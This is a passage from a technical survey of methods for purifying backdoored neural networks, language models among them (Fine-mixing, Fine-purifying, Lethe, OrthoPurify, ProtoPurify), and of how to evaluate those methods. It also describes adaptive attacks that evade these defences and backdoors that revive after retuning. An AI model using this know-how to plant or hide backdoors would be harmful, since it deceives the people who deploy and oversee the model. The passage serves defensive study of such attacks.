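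The useful weight *a* also pays a price. Suppose its reference value is 0 and the clean loss is (*a* − 1)², so the task wants *a* = 1. The best compromise is *a* = 1/(1 + λ):

| λ | Useful weight *a* | Trigger weight *b*, after enough steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Unchanged |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | Back to the reference |
| 1 | 0.50 | Back to the reference |
| 9 | 0.10 | Back to the reference |

In this model the user should choose a small λ and train for a long time. That advice is less reliable for real networks, because one weight can serve both the task and the backdoor. The penalty also erases any skill that the clean examples don't exercise, because it acts on such a skill the same way it acts on a backdoor. With 64 examples, the erased skills could include much of what the user wanted from the suspect.

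### Fine-mixing

Fine-mixing replaces the slow pull with a single jump. The user copies the suspect, sets a random selection of its weights back to their reference values, and then fine-tunes the result on the small clean dataset. The mixed weights are

*w*ᵐⁱˣ = *m* · *w*ˢᵘˢᵖᵉᶜᵗ + (1 − *m*) · *w*ʳᵉᶠ,

where *m* is 1 for each weight that the user keeps from the suspect and 0 for each one that goes back. The share of weights kept is ρ. Here is an invented example with five weights and ρ = 0.4:

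| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Suspect | 0.56 | −0.26 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| *m* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.56 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

If the third weight carries the backdoor, the user was lucky to lose it, because it had a 40% chance of staying. Over millions of weights, the mixed model keeps about 40% of both the useful and the harmful changes from the stranger's training. Fine-tuning on clean data then rebuilds only the useful ones. Both steps matter. When Zhang and colleagues mixed at a ρ of about 0.3 and skipped the fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared but clean accuracy fell sharply.

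To choose ρ, the user raises it from 0 in small steps. For each value they mix, fine-tune for 640 steps and measure clean accuracy, stopping at the first value that reaches a target. For SST-2 the target was 89%, and the search ended between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the attack, so the purified model kept at most 30% of the suspect's weights outside the word embeddings.

Averaged over seven attacks on SST-2, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 16.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning and fine-pruning left the ASR at 100%. A clean model with 89% accuracy would have an ASR of roughly 11%, so 16.6% is probably only a few points above a clean model's. The method was less reliable on longer film reviews, where one attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

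Choosing ρ requires more data than the headline figure of 64 examples. Zhang and colleagues checked the accuracy target on a separate clean validation set. With 64 examples and a true accuracy of about 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which is too large to check a target set 2 or 3 points below full performance.

With more clean data, the user can also keep less of the suspect model's weights. The next table shows one attack on QNLI, with a fixed sentence as the trigger and a target accuracy of 80%. Before treatment, the model had a clean accuracy of 90.5% and an ASR of 100%.

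| Clean examples | Official BERT, tuned on those examples alone | Share of suspect kept (ρ) | ASR after Fine-mixing | Clean accuracy after Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 0.30 | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| 128 | 67.3% | 0.25 | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| 256 | 70.1% | 0.20 | 60.7% | 81.9% |
| 512 | 75.2% | 0.10 | 21.9% | 80.3% |

In the first row, no value of ρ brought the ASR below 70%. In the last row, the official BERT would have given the user 75.2% accuracy with no inherited backdoor. Using the suspect model added about five points but left some risk, a trade-off many users would reject.

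### Cleaning the word embeddings

Some attacks on text models change little except the trigger word's embedding, the vector the model uses to represent that word. Fine-tuning on 64 sentences doesn't repair the embedding, because a rare trigger word almost certainly doesn't appear in them.

Fine-mixing therefore treats the embeddings separately, with a step called E-PUR. For each word *i*, the user computes

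‖δᵢ‖ / log(max(*f*ᵢ, 20)),

where δᵢ is the difference between the word's embedding in the suspect and in the reference, and *f*ᵢ is how often the word occurs in ordinary text. Common words move further in honest fine-tuning because training meets them more often, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the movement grows roughly with the logarithm of the frequency. A trigger is rare in ordinary text but common in the poisoned data, so it moves too far for its frequency.

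If "the" occurs a million times, "cf" occurs ten times, and both embeddings moved by 1.2, then "the" scores 1.2/13.8 = 0.09 and "cf" scores 1.2/3.0 = 0.40. In a real backdoored model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The user resets the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words to their reference values and keeps the rest.

Against an attack that changes only the embedding, adding E-PUR to Fine-mixing lowered the ASR on SST-2 from 44.6% to 14.3%. E-PUR helps much less when the backdoor is in the other layers, and it can't find a trigger that has no particular words, such as a grammatical structure. The random mixing worked against a grammatical trigger, leaving an ASR of 22.1%.

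### Resetting only the weights that drifted abnormally

Random mixing discards useful changes along with harmful ones. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes Fine-purifying, which estimates how likely each weight's change is to be harmless.

The estimate uses a theory of how noise in training moves weights around. Under its assumptions, the expected squared change in a weight is proportional to the curvature of the loss on the training data, which measures how sharply the loss bends as that weight moves. The user can't see the attacker's data but can estimate curvature on clean examples, from the average squared gradient. The method then scores each weight by

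*r*ᵢ = δᵢ² / *H*ᵢ,

where δᵢ is now the weight's change from the reference and *H*ᵢ is the curvature on clean data. A high score means that the weight moved further than the clean task explains.

The user converts the score into a probability *p*ᵢ that the weight is clean, and keeps that share of the change:

*w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢʳᵉᶠ + *p*ᵢ δᵢ, with *p*ᵢ = ℓᵢ/(ℓᵢ + 1) and ℓᵢ = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] √(*k*ₚ/*k*c) exp[−(*r*ᵢ/2)(1/*k*c − 1/*k*ₚ)].

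Here ρ is the user's guess at the share of clean weights, *k*c is the average score of that share of weights with the lowest scores, and *k*ₚ is the average score of the others. Take ρ = 0.5, *k*c = 1 and *k*ₚ = 9, all invented, and two weights that both moved by 0.06:

| Curvature on clean data | Score *r* | Probability clean | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0036 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.039 |
| 0.0004 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

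The second weight goes back almost to the reference. After this step, the user fine-tunes on clean data as before.

The tests covered four text tasks, two encoders (BERT and RoBERTa) and two kinds of trigger, with only eight clean examples per class. The table gives the averages.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.8% | 91.9% |
| Fine-mixing | 36.5% | 85.6% |
| Reset by size of change alone | 38.1% | 85.8% |
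| Fine-purifying | 23.6% | 86.2% |

Dividing by curvature therefore accounts for most of the gain. But the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, even after the model lost nearly six points of accuracy, and the advantage over Fine-mixing was uneven. For RoBERTa with a trigger word, the two methods left attack success rates of 17.6% and 18.1%.

Fine-purifying assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by ordinary gradient training, so its theory doesn't cover an edit like Lazarus, which rewrites a few dormant neurons by hand. The edited weights would probably still score very high, since they change a lot and have almost no curvature on clean data. But if the reference contains the backdoor, resetting weights to it preserves or restores the backdoor.

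### When the exact clean copy is missing

Sometimes the user knows the architecture but not which release the untrusted model was built from. The 2023 tests suggest that a related model can serve as the reference instead. With a version of BERT adapted to financial text in place of the original, the average ASR after Fine-purifying was 26.5%, compared with 28.8% with the true original. With a legal version of RoBERTa in place of the original, the ASR rose from 18.4% to 27.0%. The paper's explanation is that versions of a model differ mainly in domain and style, and hardly at all along the directions that matter for the task or the attack. Two substitutes are limited evidence for such a general claim, and the substitute must itself be clean.

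A user who has no related model to use as a reference can set *w*ʳᵉᶠ to zero in the distance penalty. This turns the penalty into weight decay, which slowly shrinks every weight during training. The model then keeps only the abilities it needs for the training data. With a small task dataset, it would lose most of its general ability, so the user would have to continue pretraining on a broad supply of unlabelled text or images. In principle, a backdoor in idle neurons fades because the training data doesn't use it, but one that shares weights with ordinary abilities may survive. Continued pretraining also takes far more computation than mixing.

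### Merging with a clean model: Lethe

Fine-mixing moves the suspect toward a reference that has never seen the task. Lethe, from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, first teaches the reference the task. The user in its threat model pays an outside company to fine-tune a language model and doesn't trust what comes back. They proceed as follows:

1. Take the original pretrained model and train a LoRA adapter on about 10% of the clean training data.
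2. Fold the adapter into the model's weights, which gives a clean model of the same shape as the suspect.
3. Merge the two models weight by weight.
4. At each use, pick out the keywords in the prompt and append their dictionary definitions.

The merge uses spherical interpolation:

*w*ᵐᵉʳᵍᵉ = [sin((1 − *t*)φ)/sin φ] · *w*ˢᵘˢᵖᵉᶜᵗ + [sin(*t*φ)/sin φ] · *w*ᶜˡᵉᵃⁿ,

where φ is the angle between the two weight vectors and *t* sets the clean model's share. Both models started from the same weights, so the angle is presumably small and the formula nearly a plain weighted average. In the paper's comparison, plain averaging did equally well overall. With *t* = 0.5, each change that only the attacker made shrinks by about half, while changes that both models learned for the task keep their full size.

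The table gives some of the results. CBA spreads its trigger over several parts of the prompt, BadEdit edits the weights directly, DTBA responds to topics spread over a conversation, and AutoPoison uses poisoned training examples. The first two rows are for emotion recognition in tweets, and the others are for chat.

| Model and attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
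|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CBA | 100% | 3.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, BadEdit | 100% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), DTBA | 75% | 16% | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), AutoPoison | 5% | 0% | 93% | 79% |

Lethe wasn't worth using in the last row's setting, because the attack hardly worked to begin with and Lethe lowered clean performance by 14 points. On models with no backdoor, Lethe changed clean accuracy by less than a point. Ordinary fine-tuning left CBA's success rate at 100% in the first row's setting, though it did slightly better than Lethe against Li and colleagues' layerwise poisoning (0.3% versus 2.0%).

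Nearly all the protection comes from the merge. In the first row's setting, merging alone reduced the ASR to 12.9%, the dictionary definitions alone left it at 98.2%, and combining them gave the 3.1%. Like a filter, the definitions also have to be used with every prompt.

The main comparison omits an obvious baseline, the clean model by itself. That model was trained on 10% of the task data (1,600 examples for the tweets), and nothing in it comes from the attacker. A user should measure its accuracy before merging and, if it is good enough, use it and discard the suspect model.

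### Removing the directions that carry the backdoor

OrthoPurify, the method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, also trains a clean model from the reference, but uses it only to decide what to remove from the suspect model. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model through a small adapter. In the main threat model, the attacker poisons the adapter's fine-tuning, and the user has the original adapter and a few clean examples.

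The user subtracts the original weights from the suspect's to get the update Δ*W* and decomposes it by singular value decomposition. This splits the update into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change lies along each. The paper reports that a backdoor hardly alters the sizes of these directions but diverts a few of them from the task to the trigger. The procedure has four steps:

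1. Fine-tune the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and decompose that update too.
2. Take the ten largest directions from each update and measure the angles between the two sets.
3. Mark as hijacked every direction in the suspect that is more than 50° from the clean set.
4. Remove the part of the suspect's update that lies along the hijacked directions *D*: *W*ᵖᵘʳᵉ = *W*ˢᵘˢᵖᵉᶜᵗ − Δ*W* *D* *D*ᵀ.

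If one row of the update is (3, 4) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), step 4 leaves (3, 0). There is no fine-tuning afterwards. Eight training steps are enough because the user needs only the directions of a clean update, which stabilize early. After two steps, the hijacked directions found this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

In six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, most directions were within 30° of the clean set and one was more than 70° away. OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate from at least 81% to 0% in all 24 main tests, which combined two models, two tasks and six attacks. When the trigger was a visible patch, LLaVA's image caption score rose from 121.5 to 125.9. The largest loss was in question answering against the VLOOD attack, where the score fell from 70.2 to 61.4.

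OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker fine-tuned all 7 billion weights instead of only the adapter, cutting the ASR of two attacks from 100% to 0%. For Liu and Zhang's faint trigger in the image encoder, which DECREE had missed, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with 2.7% for a clean model. OrthoPurify needs the encoder's original weights and DECREE doesn't, so this result doesn't make it a better detector. The user also has to compare enough directions, since several attacks kept a high ASR with three instead of ten.

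ProtoPurify works on the same principle but learns in advance what a backdoor looks like. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, designed it for a company that cleans other people's models and has no data for their tasks. The company needs the clean base model, and works as follows:

1. For many combinations of public dataset and known attack, fine-tune the base model twice with the same settings, once on clean data and once with the attack. The difference between the two results is a backdoor vector.
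2. Combine the vectors from each dataset into a prototype, for example by averaging them. Pick the prototype whose direction is most similar to the suspect's update.
3. Compare the update with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is low in the early layers and then rises sharply. Leave the layers before the rise alone.
4. In each later layer, decompose the update into components and score each one by its overlap with the prototype. Multiply those with unusually high scores by 1 − α, where α = 1 removes them completely.

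The company can reuse its prototypes for every suspect built on the same architecture, so it needs to do step 1 only once per architecture. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the paper reports that ProtoPurify reduced attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, with a low of 1.6%, while clean performance fell by less than 3%. The researchers excluded prototypes built from the dataset under test, so the method wasn't relying on prior exposure to the same data. However, it does rely on different backdoors changing the weights in similar ways, and the paper's evidence for that similarity comes from four attack methods. A backdoor planted by a very different method might resemble none of the prototypes, and ProtoPurify might then fail to recognise it.

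### Adaptive attacks by the defences' own designers

The five methods' designers also tested them against adaptive attackers. The designers had no interest in seeing their own defences fail, so these attacks give a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. The table compares four of the methods, each on its own task and model. The Lethe row is for Llama-2.

| Method | What the attacker did | ASR after defence, ordinary attack | ASR after defence, adaptive attack |
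|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing | Penalised the trigger word's embedding in training | 14.2% | 21.9% |
| Fine-purifying | Planted the backdoor with small weight changes, by three techniques | 24.7% | 14.7% to 27.0% |
| Lethe | Subtracted a clean model from the backdoored one | 3.1% | 15.3% |
| OrthoPurify | Penalised changes outside the clean directions | 0% | 0% |

The Fine-mixing attacker targets only E-PUR, not the random mixing. Randomness does seem to help, since a variant that keeps the weights that changed most, instead of a random selection, left an ASR of 59.5% against the same attacker. The attacks on Fine-purifying use existing techniques for planting a backdoor with few side effects, and none directly minimises the score *r*, which an attacker who had read the paper would try to do.

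Lethe tests an adaptive attacker who trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one to try to cancel the user's merge. This partly restored the attack, raising its success rate after defence to between 8.6% and 15.3% on five models. The paper reports a fall from 99.7% to 8.59% on the original Llama, which slightly overstates the defence's effect because 99.7% is the ordinary attack's rate. The adaptive attack started at 70.7%.

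An attacker trying to evade OrthoPurify faces a trade-off between hiding the backdoor and keeping it effective. With a weak penalty, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time before purification, and OrthoPurify removed it. With a slightly stronger penalty, the backdoor collapsed even without a defence. But the defender also adapted, lowering the angle threshold from 50° to 20°. Benign directions can be up to 30° from the clean set, so the lower threshold risks removing some of them, although clean performance held up in this test of one attack on one model. The paper recommends always using the lowest threshold that preserves performance, but users need enough clean data to measure performance.

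Chen and colleagues likewise report that ProtoPurify withstands attackers who know how it works. The method builds its prototypes from public datasets and known attacks, so an attacker can build them too, and could then train a backdoor to avoid them.

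## Measuring whether a purification method works

Published attack success rates (ASR) for purification methods come from experiments in which the researchers planted the backdoor and so knew its trigger. A user with a suspect checkpoint doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure ASR before or after purification. They can measure clean accuracy, but that barely depends on whether the backdoor is still there. The user therefore has to judge the method by its results on other models, either those in published benchmarks or copies of the suspect checkpoint in which they have planted their own backdoor.

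### Planting a test backdoor

To plant a test backdoor, the user copies the suspect model, trains the copy on some of their own data with a trigger they choose, and checks that the new backdoor works. They purify the copy with the same settings they intend to use on the suspect and measure the ASR for their own trigger. Then they discard the copy and purify the original suspect.

If the planted backdoor survives, the purification settings are too weak. If it disappears, the result is less conclusive, because the attacker's backdoor may still survive, as it did in Xu and colleagues' document retriever.

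The result also depends on the kind of backdoor the user plants. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested four defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models that sort news articles by topic. Some models had a dirty-label backdoor, where the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels, and others had a clean-label backdoor, where the labels stay correct. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a rare-token trigger.

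| Defence | Dirty-label backdoor | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.9% |
| BEEAR | 7.4% | 86.5% |
| CROW | 8.9% | 85.8% |
| DeCE | 48.6% | 54.1% |
| RepGuard | 88.6% | 18.7% |

The ranking reverses almost completely. A user who planted only a dirty-label backdoor would choose BEEAR, which does almost nothing against the other kind. It is therefore worth planting several backdoors with different triggers and labelling, including at least one with few poisoned examples. It is also worth reserving one trigger for the final test and not using it to choose settings.

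### What to measure

As with any attack success rate (ASR), the tester leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. The tester also needs the ASR of a clean model on the same triggered inputs, a comparison that *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) makes. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, gives an extreme example of why this matters, using a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average ASR was 88.9%, but the untouched model already complied with 83.2% of the same triggered requests. A perfect purification would have lowered the ASR by less than six points and looked like a failure. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average ASR was 89.8% with the backdoor and 15.8% without it.

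A purified model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still give wrong answers on triggered inputs. For example, a classifier might stop labeling a triggered stop sign "speed limit" and label it "yield" instead. Testers can check for this with recovery accuracy, which *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) defines as accuracy on triggered inputs scored against their correct labels.

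An evaluation should measure clean accuracy on the user's own task and on abilities the tuning data don't cover, such as French in a multilingual model pruned with English reviews. It is also useful to purify a clean model and take the same measurements, since most suspect checkpoints are probably clean. *TARE* (2026) gives similar advice in its subtitle, "Weigh a Never-Poisoned Twin Before Reading Backdoor-Defense Costs".

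Results vary from run to run. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the strength of an attack often varies a lot with the random choice of images to poison. Averaging over several runs helps, but the average can mislead a user who will purify only once. Suppose five runs leave attack success rates of 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 61%. The average is about 14%, but no run had a rate near that, and the user has about a one-in-five chance of failure.

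A method's computing time should include the search for settings. Testing ten settings on three planted backdoors, with five runs of each combination, takes 150 purifications. At the speeds Wu and Wang measured on a small image network, these would take 10 hours with ANP and 60 hours with fine-pruning.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a user purifies a copy with a planted backdoor, tries the trigger on 300 inputs, and sees no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

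*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A backdoor that still works 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of never succeeding in 300 independent trials. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* independent trials rule out success rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

Whether a 1% attack success rate is acceptable depends on how often the attacker can try. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once 63% of the time. This might be tolerable for a spam filter, but not for an agent that can send out a company's passwords.

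Small differences from a clean baseline are also hard to establish. If the purified model has an ASR of 4% on 900 triggered images and a clean one has 3%, the difference has a standard error of nearly a percentage point, so it could easily be chance. The calculation also covers only the trigger that the user tested, so three hundred trials with a white square provide no evidence about a faint pattern across the whole image.

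### BackdoorBench

Comparing methods fairly requires running them all on the same models with the same data, which is the purpose of BackdoorBench. Its code includes 20 attacks on image classifiers and 32 defences. The main comparison tests 16 defences against 12 attacks on four kinds of network and four datasets with 10 to 200 classes, with 0.1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. It produced 11,492 results. Some of the defences clean the training data or change how the model is trained, rather than purify a trained model.

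With 5% of the data poisoned, most defences weakened most backdoors without a large loss of clean accuracy. The simplest attack, BadNets, was easy to remove. Blended, a 2017 attack, resisted most defences on all four datasets. Most defences did much worse on the dataset with 200 classes than on the other three, and recovery accuracy fell further short of the ideal as the number of classes grew.

I-BAU and Wu and Wang's ANP did relatively well at all five poisoning rates on the ten-class task, apart from a few attacks. I-BAU searches for input changes that fool the model and trains it to ignore them. Changing ANP's pruning threshold strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy, while changing I-BAU's main setting had little effect. This favours I-BAU, because a user who can't see the ASR can't tell when a setting is wrong.

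Poisoning more data didn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. Against four defences that rely on fine-tuning, including plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning, ASR after the defence rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased. In one attack that Wu and colleagues examined in detail, the model backdoored with 5% poisoned data already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly moved its weights. With 10% poisoned, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. But against CLP, which prunes neurons without using any data, ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate.

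A test at one poisoning rate can favour one type of defence. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* uses BackdoorBench's models with 10% poisoning by default, the rate at which fine-tuning tends to look best. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor would probably use a lower rate.

### How much clean data the defender gets

BackdoorBench gives its fine-tuning defences 5% of the training set (2,500 images for the standard ten-class task), and its published analysis doesn't vary that amount, though smaller studies do. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) gave existing methods 1,000 images, fewer than the original papers had used, and found that the shortage lowered clean accuracy by as much as 10%.

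*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) gave the defences only ten images, one per class. Against BadNets, ANP left an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.3% and NAD left 2.7%, but AWM left 65%. The first two results are impressive, though nearly every method can remove BadNets. A user with little data should look at clean accuracy at least as closely as ASR.

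### BackdoorLLM

BackdoorLLM covers eight attacks on language models and seven defences. Five of the attacks fine-tune a model on poisoned instructions. The others edit the weights directly, alter the model's internal activity while it runs, or put corrupted examples of reasoning in the prompt. The prompt attack, BadChain, worked better on more capable models, and purification can't stop it because the weights are clean.

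Backdoors planted by direct editing worked less well in larger models. BadEdit's trigger made GPT-2 give film reviews the attacker's label 99.5% of the time, but in Llama-3-8B-Instruct it raised the rate only from 48.1% to 60.7%.

Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400 raised the attack success rate of three jailbreaking backdoors by only 5 to 9 points.

Li and colleagues tested the defences against only the five poisoning attacks and on only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. One kind of backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests with a fixed message, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. The table leaves out the seventh defence, which asks GPT-4 to spot prompts containing a trigger. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

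| Defence | ASR, refusal backdoors | ASR, jailbreaking backdoors | Perplexity, refusal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
| Storing weights at 4-bit precision | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.56 |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.2% | 7.66 |
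| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |

The 84.2% in the first row comes from the benchmark's table of attacks. Its table of defences gives 96.1% for jailbreaking with no defence, but the five figures behind that average are identical to those for the film review task, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. Every defence appears to help by at least 10 points when compared with 96.1%, but only CleanGen clearly helps when compared with 84.2%. CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model writes instead of changing the model's weights, and no method that changed the weights had a real effect on the jailbreaking backdoors.

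Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to unlearn than a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which has no single output to suppress. They also suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training. Either way, removing a refusal backdoor is weak evidence that a method can remove the backdoors a user has more reason to fear.

CleanGen's average of 0.09% is also doubtful. The refusal test has 200 prompts, so a single success would be 0.5%. The figure may be a fraction mislabeled as a percentage, in which case the true average is 9%.

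The temperature result has a different problem. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and a search over settings led to 3.0 for the refusal task and 0.5 for jailbreaking. At 3.0, most models write close to gibberish, which would certainly interrupt a fixed refusal. Perplexity stayed at 7.66, most likely because it depends on the model's predictions, not its sampling. A real user couldn't have run the search, since it requires knowing the trigger.

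### What TrojAI found

Researchers who plant their own backdoors can adjust their defence until it works on them. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019, avoided this by having separate teams build the models and the defences. Teams submitted their software, and government evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the test rounds, which covered images, text, malware detection, game-playing agents and, near the end, language models.

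The teams settled on two approaches to detection, analysing the weights and searching for the trigger. Analysing the weights was fast and often very accurate. One such method scored a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two of the three malware rounds, but 0.72 in the other and 0.75 on networks that locate objects in images. Accuracy also tended to fall as models grew, and the classifiers needed many example models to learn from. Searching for the trigger took more computing time but did better on large models.

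Detectors from both approaches tended to overfit to the round they were built for. Changes in the backdoored models' learning rate or number of training epochs could make them less accurate, and a detector for images needed substantial work before it was useful for text. Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that behave much like triggers.

One experiment took detectors trained on strong backdoors and tested them on weaker ones. For models that answer questions about a text, the median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. For language models, four detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, but their results were mixed on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst fell to roughly chance. A purification method that only weakens a backdoor might therefore leave a model that passes a scan, so a clean scan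 afterwards is poor evidence of success.

The TrojAI programme later turned to removing backdoors. The evaluators gave each team a mixture of clean and backdoored models without saying which were which, then tested the treated models on clean and triggered data. In a round on street-sign classifiers, a simple weight-pruning baseline left the backdoored models with an ASR of 24% and clean accuracy of 71%. It left the clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so a test on backdoored models alone would have missed the worst damage.

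The best entry in that comparison left an ASR of 7% and accuracy of at least 96% on both kinds of model. It corrects the network's activations for each input instead of repairing the weights. It was trained on 288 street-sign networks, half of them backdoored, a collection few users could assemble.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean. They are more pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete. The programme did little work on models with more than 7 billion parameters and didn't cover agents, so its better results don't carry over to many of the models people download now.

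### Why published numbers rarely compare

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (a standard ten-class task), and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which is much harder and has 1,000 classes. Most tests used visible patches and dirty labels, and researchers almost never reported running time or memory. Abad and colleagues reran selected defences in over 3,000 experiments with harder data and less obvious triggers, and many did substantially worse than originally reported.

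Two results on the same dataset measure different things if the methods were given different numbers of clean images, such as ten and 2,500, or tested against different attacks, such as BadNets and Blended. Even with the same attacks and the same amount of clean data, fine-pruning's results differed between Li, Jiang and Yi's tests and Wu and Wang's.

Papers also differ in how they choose settings. If researchers pick the threshold that gives the lowest ASR on the trigger they report, a user who doesn't know the trigger can't reproduce the result. DeCNIP's search had a milder form of this problem, since it also relied on the planted trigger. A fairer rule uses only what a user can measure. For example, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* pruned until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 5%, regardless of ASR.

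Definitions of success vary, but according to *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), researchers usually count a defence as successful if it brings the attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. At an ASR of 20%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Scores that combine safety and usefulness

Benchmarks often rank methods by one number, which has to trade a lower ASR against lost accuracy. BackdoorBench uses the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

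DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

TrojAI uses a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

For language models, accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table applies both to an invented ten-class model that starts with 93% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate (ASR).

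| Result of the treatment | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accuracy 10%, ASR 0% | 0.585 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy 83%, ASR 0% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy 93%, ASR 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under DER, a model reduced to guessing scores better than one left alone. Fidelity handles that case more sensibly, but neither score separates the models in the last two rows, which would suit different users. A hospital might prefer the model that loses ten points of accuracy, while a photo-sorting app might prefer the one with the remaining backdoor.

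Both scores also compare the ASR with zero rather than with a clean model's ASR. Perfectly purifying the backdoored Mistral model would lower its ASR from 88.9% to the untouched model's 83.2%, giving a Fidelity of about 0.06.

Fidelity alone can be a misleading measure of purification. In a late-2024 snapshot of TrojAI's leaderboard for language models, the top entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, although its average attack success rate (ASR) was still 66%. Clean models probably raised the score, because TrojAI gives them full marks for the ASR part. The entry with the lowest ASR, 41%, scored 0.25 on MMLU, which is what a model would get by guessing.

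## Attackers who expect purification

Fidelity and DER both use a low attack success rate (ASR) as the sign that purification worked. But a backdoor can stop firing either because training erased what the network learned about the trigger or because it only weakened the link between the trigger and the output. In the second case, a small change can restore the backdoor. The pruning-aware attack and ProtoPurify's adaptive tests only measured whether the backdoor still worked right after purification. An attacker can also plan for what happens later, for instance by releasing a checkpoint whose backdoor doesn't work until the user adapts the model.

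### Retuning a purified model

Sha and colleagues had seen a super-fine-tuned classifier relearn its old backdoor faster than a clean one would learn it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) systematically tested five defences for the same effect. One was feature shift tuning (FST), which four of the five researchers had introduced a year earlier.

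The retuning test trains the purified model for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label. It uses so few poisoned images because a clean model would learn the backdoor from more. If the purified model's ASR jumps and a clean model's doesn't, the purified model must have kept something from the original backdoor.

They also tested "exact purification", which fine-tunes the backdoored model on images that carry the real trigger and the correct label. A user can't do this without knowing the trigger, but it shows what thorough removal looks like. The table shows results averaged over four attacks on a ten-class image classifier, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

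| Model | Clean accuracy before retuning | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |

(FT-SAM fine-tunes towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the model against it.)

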